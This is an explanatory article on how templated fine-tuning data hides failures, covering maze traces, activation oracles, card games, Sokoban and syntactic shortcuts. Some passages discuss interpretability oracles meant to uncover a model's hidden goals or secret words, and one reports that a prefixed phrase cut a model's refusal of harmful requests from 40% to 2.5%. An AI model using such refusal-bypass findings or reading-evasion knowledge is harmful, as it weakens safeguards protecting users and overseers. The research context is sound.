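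The model trained on swapped traces solves mazes better, but its training loss would probably be higher. A maze largely determines its own A* trace, so a model can in principle predict a correct trace almost perfectly. A swapped trace describes walls that aren't in the model's input, so the lowest achievable loss is higher on swapped traces.

### How much the swapped steps explain

The model trained on swapped steps solved 89.1% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, while the model trained on correct steps solved 56.2%. This advantage carried over to the caves, where they solved 95.4% and 62.1%, so the gap there is not clear evidence that irrelevant steps help a model generalise. With a different random seed, the gap on caves shrank to 21.5 points, which is still large. Among the models trained on corridors, correct and swapped steps gave similar results on two other kinds of corridor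 maze.

Training on correct steps may have given worse results on mazes with randomly placed walls because a model that tries to search the real maze can get lost. Across all the test mazes, 31% of the traces from the model trained on correct steps contained a malformed step, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped steps. The models trained on correct steps often kept writing until the 32,000-token limit and never gave a valid path.

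It is harder to explain why irrelevant steps work better than no steps. The extra tokens may give a model more room to compute before it outputs a path, or training on them may help in some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the steps act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever they mean to a human reader. Part of the difference could also come from the learning rate, which was the same for all the models. The model trained on paths alone might have done better with a different one.

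Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either one alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 corridor mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every trace swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that for correct traces. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on both kinds can't rely on the search to find the path, but it can't safely ignore the search either.

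Even the models trained on correct steps had not really learned A*. On new corridor mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a valid trace, but a model trained on 50,000 mazes did much worse when the search was longer than any in its training data. On the longest searches it solved 16.2% of the mazes, and only about half of those solutions had a valid trace. A model trained on corridors solved five of 100 grids with no maze between start and goal.

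Reinforcement learning further weakened the connection between valid traces and correct paths. For the model trained on correct steps, it raised accuracy on mazes with randomly placed walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### The same test with a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the search steps written out as English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models:

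| Training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct steps, then path | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Steps from another maze, then path | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The results support only part of the original finding. Swapped steps did little harm on corridor mazes, and Qwen again learned to solve mazes while writing searches that were entirely invalid. But the swapped steps didn't help, since training on paths alone was slightly better on corridors and much better on caves.

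The content of the steps also mattered this time. On mazes with long corridors, correct steps beat swapped ones by 23 points, and every correct path came with a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that Qwen may have seen maze problems in pretraining and needed to learn only the answer format. If so, extra tokens had little left to improve. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model should therefore not expect meaningless steps to work as well as real ones.

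### Copying filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, come between the question and the answer and, unlike swapped steps, are the same in every example. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, does better at arithmetic with filler than without it, perhaps because it uses the extra tokens for computation that never appears in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-235B to do the same by fine-tuning it on filler sequences from Opus.

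Baherwani and colleagues used counting or rows of dots as filler. They trained Qwen on the whole output in some runs and on the answer alone in others, and some runs used only the problems that Opus had solved with filler. In every case, Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and its arithmetic improved, but it was just as accurate when it answered without filler. The researchers explain that whatever Opus computes during the filler stays in its internal states and leaves no record in the text, so a student that imitates the text cannot learn it.

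Filler consists entirely of template text, so a model that reproduces it can have a token accuracy close to 100% and still get every answer wrong.

The researchers also tested the same fine-tuned model with and without filler, which separated the benefit of training on the data from the benefit of writing the extra tokens. A similar comparison would be useful for the mazes, because the main maze results compare models with different training, so the swapped steps could have helped in either way. An effect through training alone is possible, since random words in place of explanations improved the model's ratings even though the model probably gave each rating before writing the words.

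### Describing another model's activations

Some researchers fine-tune models to describe another model's internal states, or activations. They hope to learn things that the other model's output doesn't reveal, such as a hidden goal. People can't read activations directly, so they can't easily tell whether a fluent description is based on them.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied data. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it describes (the target model). The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own internal state h:

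h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives every activation the same length as the state it joins, so the oracle can take activations from any layer without further adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered open questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone it should use. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations.

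Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that others had fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which a model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word wasn't in the text, so it must have got some information from the activations.

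### Answer formats in the training data

These experiments come close to comparing free-form with templated answers. An oracle trained only on the open questions was about as good as the best earlier activation-reading methods on three tests with hidden information. Adding yes-or-no questions and then token prediction usually improved the results, and the full mixture was best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

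Part of that improvement came from having more data, so Karvonen and colleagues also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. One contained only the two kinds of question, and the other was 60% token prediction. The oracle trained on the second set did better on most tests, so variety helped even with less question-and-answer data.

This doesn't settle whether free-form answers teach more than templated ones, because the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty. A proper test, which none of the studies discussed here ran, would train one oracle on yes-or-no answers and another on prose answers to the same questions about the same activations.

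High accuracy on yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee good descriptions either. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B that scored 84% to 93% on three kinds of classification it hadn't trained on, where guessing gives 50%. The questions concerned things like the language or topic of a text, which an oracle can work out if it recovers a few words, though the researchers took the scores as a sign that it had learned to read activations in general.

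### Vague and invented answers

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, reports tests of the published Qwen3 oracles on new tasks. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to 77 questions to be vague or generic. Some of the more specific answers were invented. When the target model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described the letters in the word "BANANA". On arithmetic problems it kept predicting 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

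The training objective may encourage both faults. When an oracle can't extract the answer from the activations, it gets the lowest loss by predicting what such answers usually contain. For a label, that would be the most common value, and in prose it is a safe generality or a typical detail, which a reader can easily mistake for a finding. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they never trained the oracle to express uncertainty, so it gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

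### Correct answers from the wrong source

An oracle can also give a correct answer without learning anything about the target model's reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper based on the post, uses the term "text inversion" for one way this happens, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from the activations and paraphrases them. In most of the oracle's training examples, the task is to recover exactly those words.

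Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some earlier tests couldn't detect whether the output depended on the activations. They gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% on average, the same as a version trained with LatentQA that received the activations. Ministral 8B scored 68% without activations and 61% with them.

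They then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only this reconstruction did at least as well as the LatentQA model on four of the six kinds of question. The LatentQA model's score on these questions therefore can't rule out that it works by recovering the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

The describing model can also draw on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about fictional people, whose tastes and countries of origin fitted common associations with their names. A LatentQA model that had never seen these facts named the right favourite board game 42% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target model, its accuracy fell to 1%. Its answers then matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts, the only ones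 the target model had learned.

The LatentQA model got nothing right when the names and attributes were entirely invented, even after training on the same kind of invented biographies. A simple probe reached 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance, so the activations contained some of the information.

Oracles with broader training do somewhat better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues built a version with shuffled facts, on which the full training set raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% for the open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. As with the synthetic biographies, a model that has learned a fact in one form may be unable to use it in another.

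### Keeping the words and changing the activations

The best control for text inversion keeps the visible words the same and changes the context in which they were written. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* uses 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target model had written both for complete problems and for problems with a missing measurement. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the phrases, and it never identified what was missing.

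The target model's activations may not have encoded that anything was missing, in which case the oracle had nothing to detect. A yes-or-no verdict can also stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. The result counts against using the oracle as it is, but it doesn't prove that the oracle's output was independent of the activations.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited the target model's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, but they kept the wording of the passage whose activations the oracle read. In one case, the target model had been checking a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and they made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed to "units digit", but those words appeared right before the passage. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct change repeated a keyword from just before the passage.

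Giving the question to a model without activations requires fewer resources. In about 2,300 places where the target model changed course, the oracle gave a correct and specific reason roughly 10% of the time. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. On topics that the Chinese government censors, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

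Oracles did detect some things that weren't apparent from the text. When the researchers steered a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, its output hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a model that read the output did not.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a control for lucky guesses. The researchers count how often descriptions of the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original mention the word trained into that model, and how often the same word appears in descriptions of the other fine-tuned models. If "moon" is as common in those, finding it in the moon model's description is not evidence that the description reflects that model's training.

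Templates in the input also caused a problem in the same project. By default, the researchers' auditing program collected descriptions of the first few tokens of each prompt. Qwen2.5's prompts always begin with the same sentence about who created the model, so the program would have received 20 copies of one description. The researchers had it use the whole text instead.

### Changes to the training

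*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes two rules for choosing training questions. The activations should contain the answer, so the researchers use text that the target model wrote. The oracle also shouldn't be able to answer by recovering nearby words. These changes made invented and vague answers modestly less common. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a separate training method, AVPO, that also aims to reduce invented descriptions.

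Another approach filters the oracle's answers without changing the oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and keeps those that agree often enough. This should catch made-up details that change from one sample to the next. It helps less when an oracle keeps giving the same wrong answers, like the one that kept predicting 10 and 12.

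*Cycle consistent activation oracles* suggests training without written target answers. One model translates an activation into text, another translates the text back, and the result should be close to the original activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, also pair a model that describes the activation with one that reconstructs it. A sentence that fits every activation doesn't help to reconstruct any particular one, so this objective doesn't reward a template. But it doesn't ensure that the text is true, because the second model could learn to decode a description that would mislead a person.

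Training an oracle on the very model it will have to examine may seem like an obvious improvement, but it can backfire. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. These are the results for copies that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game:

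| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

(The 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, but their Taboo models were based on Gemma and had trained mostly on ordinary chat, which may have made the word harder to find.)

The likely reason is that the secret word left the same trace in all of an oracle's training examples. Every oracle trained on the same questions and answers, and the word had no bearing on which answer was right, so the oracle could learn to disregard it as a constant, which is as uninformative in the input as a template is in the target. The drop from 94% to 71% suggests that training on a Taboo model also did some general harm. With copies that had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the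 secret word, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other.

The oracle hadn't lost the information, since Bersia and Gaintseva could probe its own internal state and identify, well above chance, the word that it didn't say. When they removed the fine-tuning changes from a group of its middle layers, the oracle became more likely to name the word. They also trained one copy with the secret word "leaf" and another with "moon". Each gave its own word a low probability and the other word a much higher one.

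## Card games and Sokoban: when fixed instructions cause the failure

In most fine-tuning datasets, every prompt gives the task instruction in the same words, so a model can learn the task without using the instruction. The model can then fail when the instruction changes. This problem is central to a dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning can teach general skills.

The dispute started with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title has since become a slogan. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning.

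### The card game

Chu and colleagues' main test is a card game. The model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. The prompt also gives the values of the jack, queen and king, which all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The reply is a JSON object with the cards, their numbers and the formula, which means that much of the text is template.

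In a second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to turn by compass point ("north", "southwest"), but the test prompt allows only relative turns ("left", "slightly right").

The researchers first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on each task. From that checkpoint they continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the changed rules:

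| Task | Starting checkpoint | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count single steps. In one published example, an overtrained model had a choice of left and right turns and answered "northwest".

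Chu and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning itself, not the data. As evidence, they trained the model on card games that included mistakes and feedback, and it still got worse under the new rule. But the mistakes and feedback only made the attempts more varied. As far as the paper shows, the face cards still always counted as 10, so the model had no reason to read the rule.

The card results also depend on how many attempts the test allowed. A model could try up to five times, with feedback after each failure. Reinforcement learning had given it practice at this, while the main supervised runs used single replies. With one attempt allowed, reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by only 0.5 points, compared with 3 points for five attempts and 6 for ten.

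Second, every test hand contained a face card, so the model always had to calculate with a number above 10, which it had never done in training. The test therefore changed the arithmetic as well as the instruction. The paper's sample test prompts are also contradictory, giving the new values at the top but still counting face cards as 10 in the description of the output format. This mistake may be only in the printed samples.

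### Right answers to the old instruction

Lin, Sang and colleagues replied in October 2025 with *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with the correct next move (up, down, left or right). In the test, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

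With the original names, Qwen solved 98% of new puzzles. With the new names it solved none.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", in which the prompt gives the new names but the program that scores the moves accepts only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles in this environment and Llama 90%. Both models could still plan a route for the boxes, but they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

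Llama did the same with the cards. It solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the face cards counted as 5. When the prompt gave a new value but the scoring kept the old one, it solved 68%. Qwen, however, solved 23% of hands when the face cards counted as 5 and 1% when only the prompt changed, so a fixed instruction doesn't explain all of its errors.

The models could follow such instructions before they learned to ignore them. Early in training, most of their replies used the names or values the prompt asked for. This share then fell quickly, except for Qwen on the card games, where it fell less.

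### Varied instructions and reasoning steps

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they varied the instruction. In each Sokoban example, they named the four moves with random words and explained in the prompt which move each word meant. For the cards, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for the three face cards. As with the synthetic biographies, this variety removes a regularity that the model would otherwise rely on.

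The second remedy was to put reasoning steps before the answer. The steps came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 replies per prompt and kept the correct ones.

These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Training | Sokoban, original names | Sokoban, new symbols | Sokoban, larger grid, two boxes | Cards, original rule | Cards, all face cards 5 | Cards, face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
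|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Reasoning steps | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied instructions fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Reasoning steps helped with harder puzzles, and combining the two gave the best result in every column. Llama's results were similar, except that reinforcement learning did better on five cards (37% against 23%).

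The column with 11, 12 and 13 shows results for Chu and colleagues' original test rule. Varying the instructions raised Qwen's score on it by one point, and Llama's from 0% to 6%. Both models did just as badly when a hand contained a number from 14 to 19. The unfamiliar arithmetic probably caused these failures, since reasoning steps alone raised the score to 86%. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported holds for renamed moves but not for the original card test.

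It is less obvious why reasoning steps helped so much when face cards counted as 5, since training always used the same rule. Perhaps the model copies each card's value from the prompt before it calculates. In Sokoban, it can reason about up and down as usual and needs the new name only for its final word, which would make it more likely to use the old name.

A third approach, penalising changes to the model's parameters, worked less well. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, up from zero, but its score with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. In the card games, no penalty raised accuracy under a new rule above 27%.

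The scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests. The experiment also covers only two puzzles and two fairly small models.

### What remains of the original claim

Lin and colleagues reproduced Chu and colleagues' observation. A model trained on bare answers under one fixed instruction fails when the instruction changes. But the training method doesn't make this failure inevitable, because the same method succeeded with different data.

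Reinforcement learning still contributed to that success, since it produced the model that wrote the reasoning steps. The student may have copied a general method that its teacher had found by trial and error. The Sokoban comparison is also weak for Llama, which solved only 43% of puzzles after reinforcement learning, even with the original names.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can also differ in how much data they get per problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem.

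Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning when the researchers gave it as many solutions, about 138,000. About 98,000 of those solutions were wrong, and including them helped. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. These results show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on a general skill, but they are weaker evidence on whether it could have produced one without a teacher trained that way.

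The length of training also matters. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on the card game at successive checkpoints. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140, then declined until supervised training ended at checkpoint 1,100. Subsequent reinforcement learning restored much of the lost accuracy but seldom exceeded the early peak. It worked only when started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, which is consistent with Chu and colleagues' finding that it could not restore a badly overtrained model's performance.

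This comparison favors supervised fine-tuning because Jin and colleagues used the test results to find the peak. The pattern also appeared outside the card game. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematical reasoning, its average on other benchmarks fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6.

Jin and colleagues also describe an advantage of reinforcement learning that better data can only partly provide. Many hands have several solutions. For example, the cards 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 24 as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. Reinforcement learning rewards both formulas, but supervised fine-tuning on data that contain only the first makes the second less likely.

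Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues used no long reasoning traces. The October 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of supervised fine-tuning. The evidence from the card game and Sokoban supports this, at least for models that can learn from a capable teacher.

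### Grammatical patterns as shortcuts

Instructions that vary can also mislead a model if their form is tied to the subject. Suppose every geography question in the training data has one sentence structure and every film question has another. The model can then use the structure alone to predict what kind of answer to give.

Language models pick up such structures easily. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, searched model outputs for recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun. They found 76% of these sequences in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of the recurring sequences from human-written text. The model they followed through pretraining had learned many of the sequences by its first saved checkpoint.

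In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) then tested whether models rely on the pattern to answer. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. One sentence for countries put "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" between the place and the country.

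To separate pattern from meaning, the researchers changed one and kept the other. Replacing words with synonyms keeps both. Antonyms keep the pattern but reverse the meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" Random words with the same parts of speech keep the pattern and destroy the meaning, and a paraphrase does the opposite. They also asked about each fact with the pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. The 7-billion-parameter model had these accuracies:

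| Wording | Pattern of the right subject | Pattern of another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | 75% | 63% |

Antonyms made almost no difference to accuracy, while borrowing another subject's pattern lowered it by about 40 points. With the training wording, accuracy fell for larger models too, by 54 points for the largest compared with 51 for the smallest.

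However, Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so every sentence says only that two things are connected. If the data include both a person's birthplace and their occupation, only the form of the sentence shows which one the model should name. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to answer by form, but not that they would rely on form over wording if the wording also made the question clear.

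Accuracy collapsed when random words filled the same grammatical pattern, so the pattern can't be the whole cue either. The models probably also relied on particular words that the antonym versions kept.

Shaib and colleagues report similar drops in released models. They counted a prompt as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with synonyms of familiar prompts and 36% with synonyms of unfamiliar ones. The sorting partly explains this drop, since the model had already failed on the unfamiliar prompts. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on the dataset.

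The researchers also placed a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises in front of 1,000 harmful requests, and OLMo-2's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they used synonyms in the same grammatical pattern, the rate fell only to 36%, so the exact words mattered much more than the grammar here.

### The blind spot of a validation set

Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models would have passed any ordinary validation. They solved over 90% of puzzles they had never seen, so they hadn't memorised positions, and their loss on the moves must have been well below the no-input loss. A larger validation set wouldn't have revealed the failure.

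Take two models. The first reads the instruction c and answers accordingly. The second ignores it and always behaves as if it had received the training instruction c₀. If every validation example contains c₀, then for every input x and reply y:

p₁(y | x, c₀) = p₂(y | x, c₀)

The two models give every token the same probability unless c changes, so with c fixed they have the same loss, token accuracy and exact match, however large the validation set is and even if the loss is zero. Training can't favour the first model either, because a constant instruction can't help reduce the loss.

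Varying the instructions lets the validation set test whether a model follows them. If each example names the moves with four random words, a model that plans perfectly but ignores which word means which move can only guess among the four. When all four moves are equally common, its average loss on the move is at least ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The Sokoban models trained with varied names could not ignore the names without incurring this loss, and their success in the fake environment dropped to zero.

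In Jin and colleagues' card game, training loss and held-out loss under the old rule kept falling after checkpoint 140, and accuracy under the old rule kept rising, while accuracy under the new rule fell throughout. A developer tracking only the first three measures would have had no warning of the failure. In the school mathematics experiments, by contrast, a rising validation loss wrongly suggested a problem.

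The same applies to Shaib and colleagues' sentences. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of such data for validation, each subject keeps its usual pattern there, so a model can still answer correctly by using the pattern.

Rewording the instruction is not enough to find the problem, because the task stays the same. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, replying only "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Each run used one fixed instruction. Choi then tested the models with ten new paraphrases and measured how much ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between them.

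For Qwen3-1.7B, the standard deviation across paraphrases fell from 0.091 before training to 0.027 or 0.030 after it, depending on the training instruction. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.033 to about 0.015. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was already small, and training with either instruction did not reliably change it.

Training with a fixed instruction therefore made the smaller models more consistent across paraphrases. They may have understood the task better, or they may have learned to ignore the instruction, since a model that ignores it altogether is also perfectly consistent. Choi didn't test instructions that asked for a different judgement, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Martin and Roger's monitors did partly ignore prompts that asked a different question.

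## How to check a fine-tuning run on templated data

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails, and every reply follows the pattern "Thank you for your order. We will send your lamp from our Leeds depot within three working days." If each word and full stop is one token, this is the 20-token reply from the earlier example, with 18 template tokens and two slots. Each email names one of ten products and one of ten depots, all equally common. A model that has learned only the template has a loss of 0.23 and a token accuracy of 91%. The five tests below can show whether the shop's model has also learned to use the email to fill the slots.

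### Step 1: Separate the template from the content

The shop should compute loss and token accuracy separately for the template and the slots. For the model that knows only the template, the 91% accuracy splits into 100% on the template and 10% on the slots. Splitting the loss also helps, because an overall loss of 0.10 can mean 1 nat per slot and 0 per template token, or 0.55 nats per slot and 0.05 per template token.

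*Discovery and recovery of crystalline materials with property-conditioned transformers* (2025) reports the format loss separately for a model that learns to write files describing crystals. The format loss fell to near zero within the first 1,000 training steps, and nearly all of the remaining loss came from the crystal structures.

This test takes almost no effort. The program that filled in the templates can also mark the slots, and if there isn't one, SHAD can label the tokens. But a low loss on the slots doesn't show how the model predicts them. It may have memorised the training emails, or, if lamps always ship from Leeds, it can predict the depot from the word "lamp" earlier in the reply.

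### Step 2: Train a copy without the input

The shop can estimate the no-input loss by training a second copy of the original model on the same replies with the emails deleted. It should keep any fixed instruction and use the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. In this example the copy should reach 0.23. If lamps always shipped from Leeds, and each other product had its own depot, the copy would reach 0.12, because only the product would be uncertain. A calculation that treated the slots as independent would give too high a loss in that case.

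The shop then compares the two models on held-out emails:

nats predicted from the input = 20 × (no-input loss − loss with the input)

If the main model's loss is 0.23, the result is zero, and there is no sign that the model has learned more than the template. If its loss is 0.10, the model has used the email to predict about 2.6 of the 4.6 nats of content.

The theory behind this comparison comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their starting point is an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, encryption doesn't reduce the information that a message carries about its subject, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else, the message is useless. They therefore define information relative to a family of models:

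usable information = lowest expected loss without the input − lowest expected loss with it

Here "lowest" means the lowest any model in the family can reach. Decrypting the message increases its usable information, although Shannon's measure stays the same. An email in a language the shop's model can't read likewise contains no usable information for that model. Usable information is zero when the input and the answer are unrelated, and it can't be negative as long as the family includes models that ignore the input.

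*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applies the definition to language models by fine-tuning once with the input and once without, then taking the difference between the held-out losses. The paper uses this difference to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given model, and the same method also works for checking a training run.

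The comparison is meaningless on the training emails. Even if the shop had mistakenly paired every reply with a random email, a model that memorised the pairs would appear to predict all 4.6 nats from the input. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of estimates made from the training sample. The limit shrinks with more examples but grows with the models' ability to fit random noise. Large language models fit noise very well, so for them the limit allows large errors.

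Even on held-out data, a gap of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the input, because overconfident mistakes can cancel the gain from correct answers. For example, a model might fill a slot correctly and with near certainty in 80% of replies, but give the right value a probability of only one in 100,000 in the rest. Its loss would then be the same as that of blind guessing. You can tell the two apart by the slot accuracy from step 1.

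A milder version of this happened to all four models that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for ten epochs on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. The models became less certain of the right label long before they started to get it wrong. After the tenth epoch, the estimate of usable information was at its lowest, but test accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

The same subtraction works for a single example. If the main model gives "lamp" a probability of 50% and the no-input copy gives it 10%, the email contributed ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If the main model gives it 2%, the value is −1.61. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which also uses this measure, interprets a negative value to mean that the model does better by ignoring the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the examples with the lowest values were mislabelled, so sorting by this value is a quick way to find errors in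 the data.

Most of the work is in the extra training run, which takes less compute than the original because the inputs are gone. The check's main weakness is that the information may come from the wrong part of the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on altered inputs from a hate speech dataset and found that just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information it could use to predict the label. The shop could run a similar test by keeping only the customer's name in each email. If that model does much better than the no-input copy, it can predict some of the answers from the names alone.

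### Step 3: Let the model write the reply

A loss of 0.10 is compatible with any exact-match rate from 0% to 100%. At 1 nat per slot, the model might give the right value a probability of 37% every time. If the nine other values share the rest equally, the right value is always the most likely and every reply is correct. If one wrong value always gets 40%, every reply is wrong. The shop therefore has to let the model write whole replies to held-out emails and count the correct ones.

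The check should include held-out emails as well as the training emails. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models completed the last 50 tokens of invented documents. Exact match rose for documents in the training set but stayed near zero for held-out ones.

Scoring the text a model writes can also change which checkpoint looks best. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes fine-tuning one of them for five epochs. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch and then rose steadily. The overlap between the model's output and the reference replies peaked later, at epoch 2 for single words and epoch 3 for pairs of words, and then dropped sharply. The developers chose two to three epochs.

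This test takes little compute when replies are 20 tokens long, since a thousand emails require 20,000 generated tokens. It takes much more for long reasoning traces. The shop should also score the slots instead of the whole text, since a reply in different words may still name the right product and depot.

Exact match on the shop's own task also doesn't measure damage to other abilities. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, while the quality of answers on the trained task held steady. But when Qwen3-8B was trained on a customer support task, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 0.78 before fine-tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

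### Step 4: Hold out names, wordings and templates separately

A random selection of held-out emails resembles the training set in every other way. It contains the same customers, instruction and reply template. The shop can learn more by changing one of these at a time:

| What is new in the test | Likely reason if only this test fails |
|---|---|
| The customers | The model has learned what particular customers usually order |
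| The wording of the instruction | The model has tied the task to particular words |
| The reply template | The model can give the answer only in its usual sentence |

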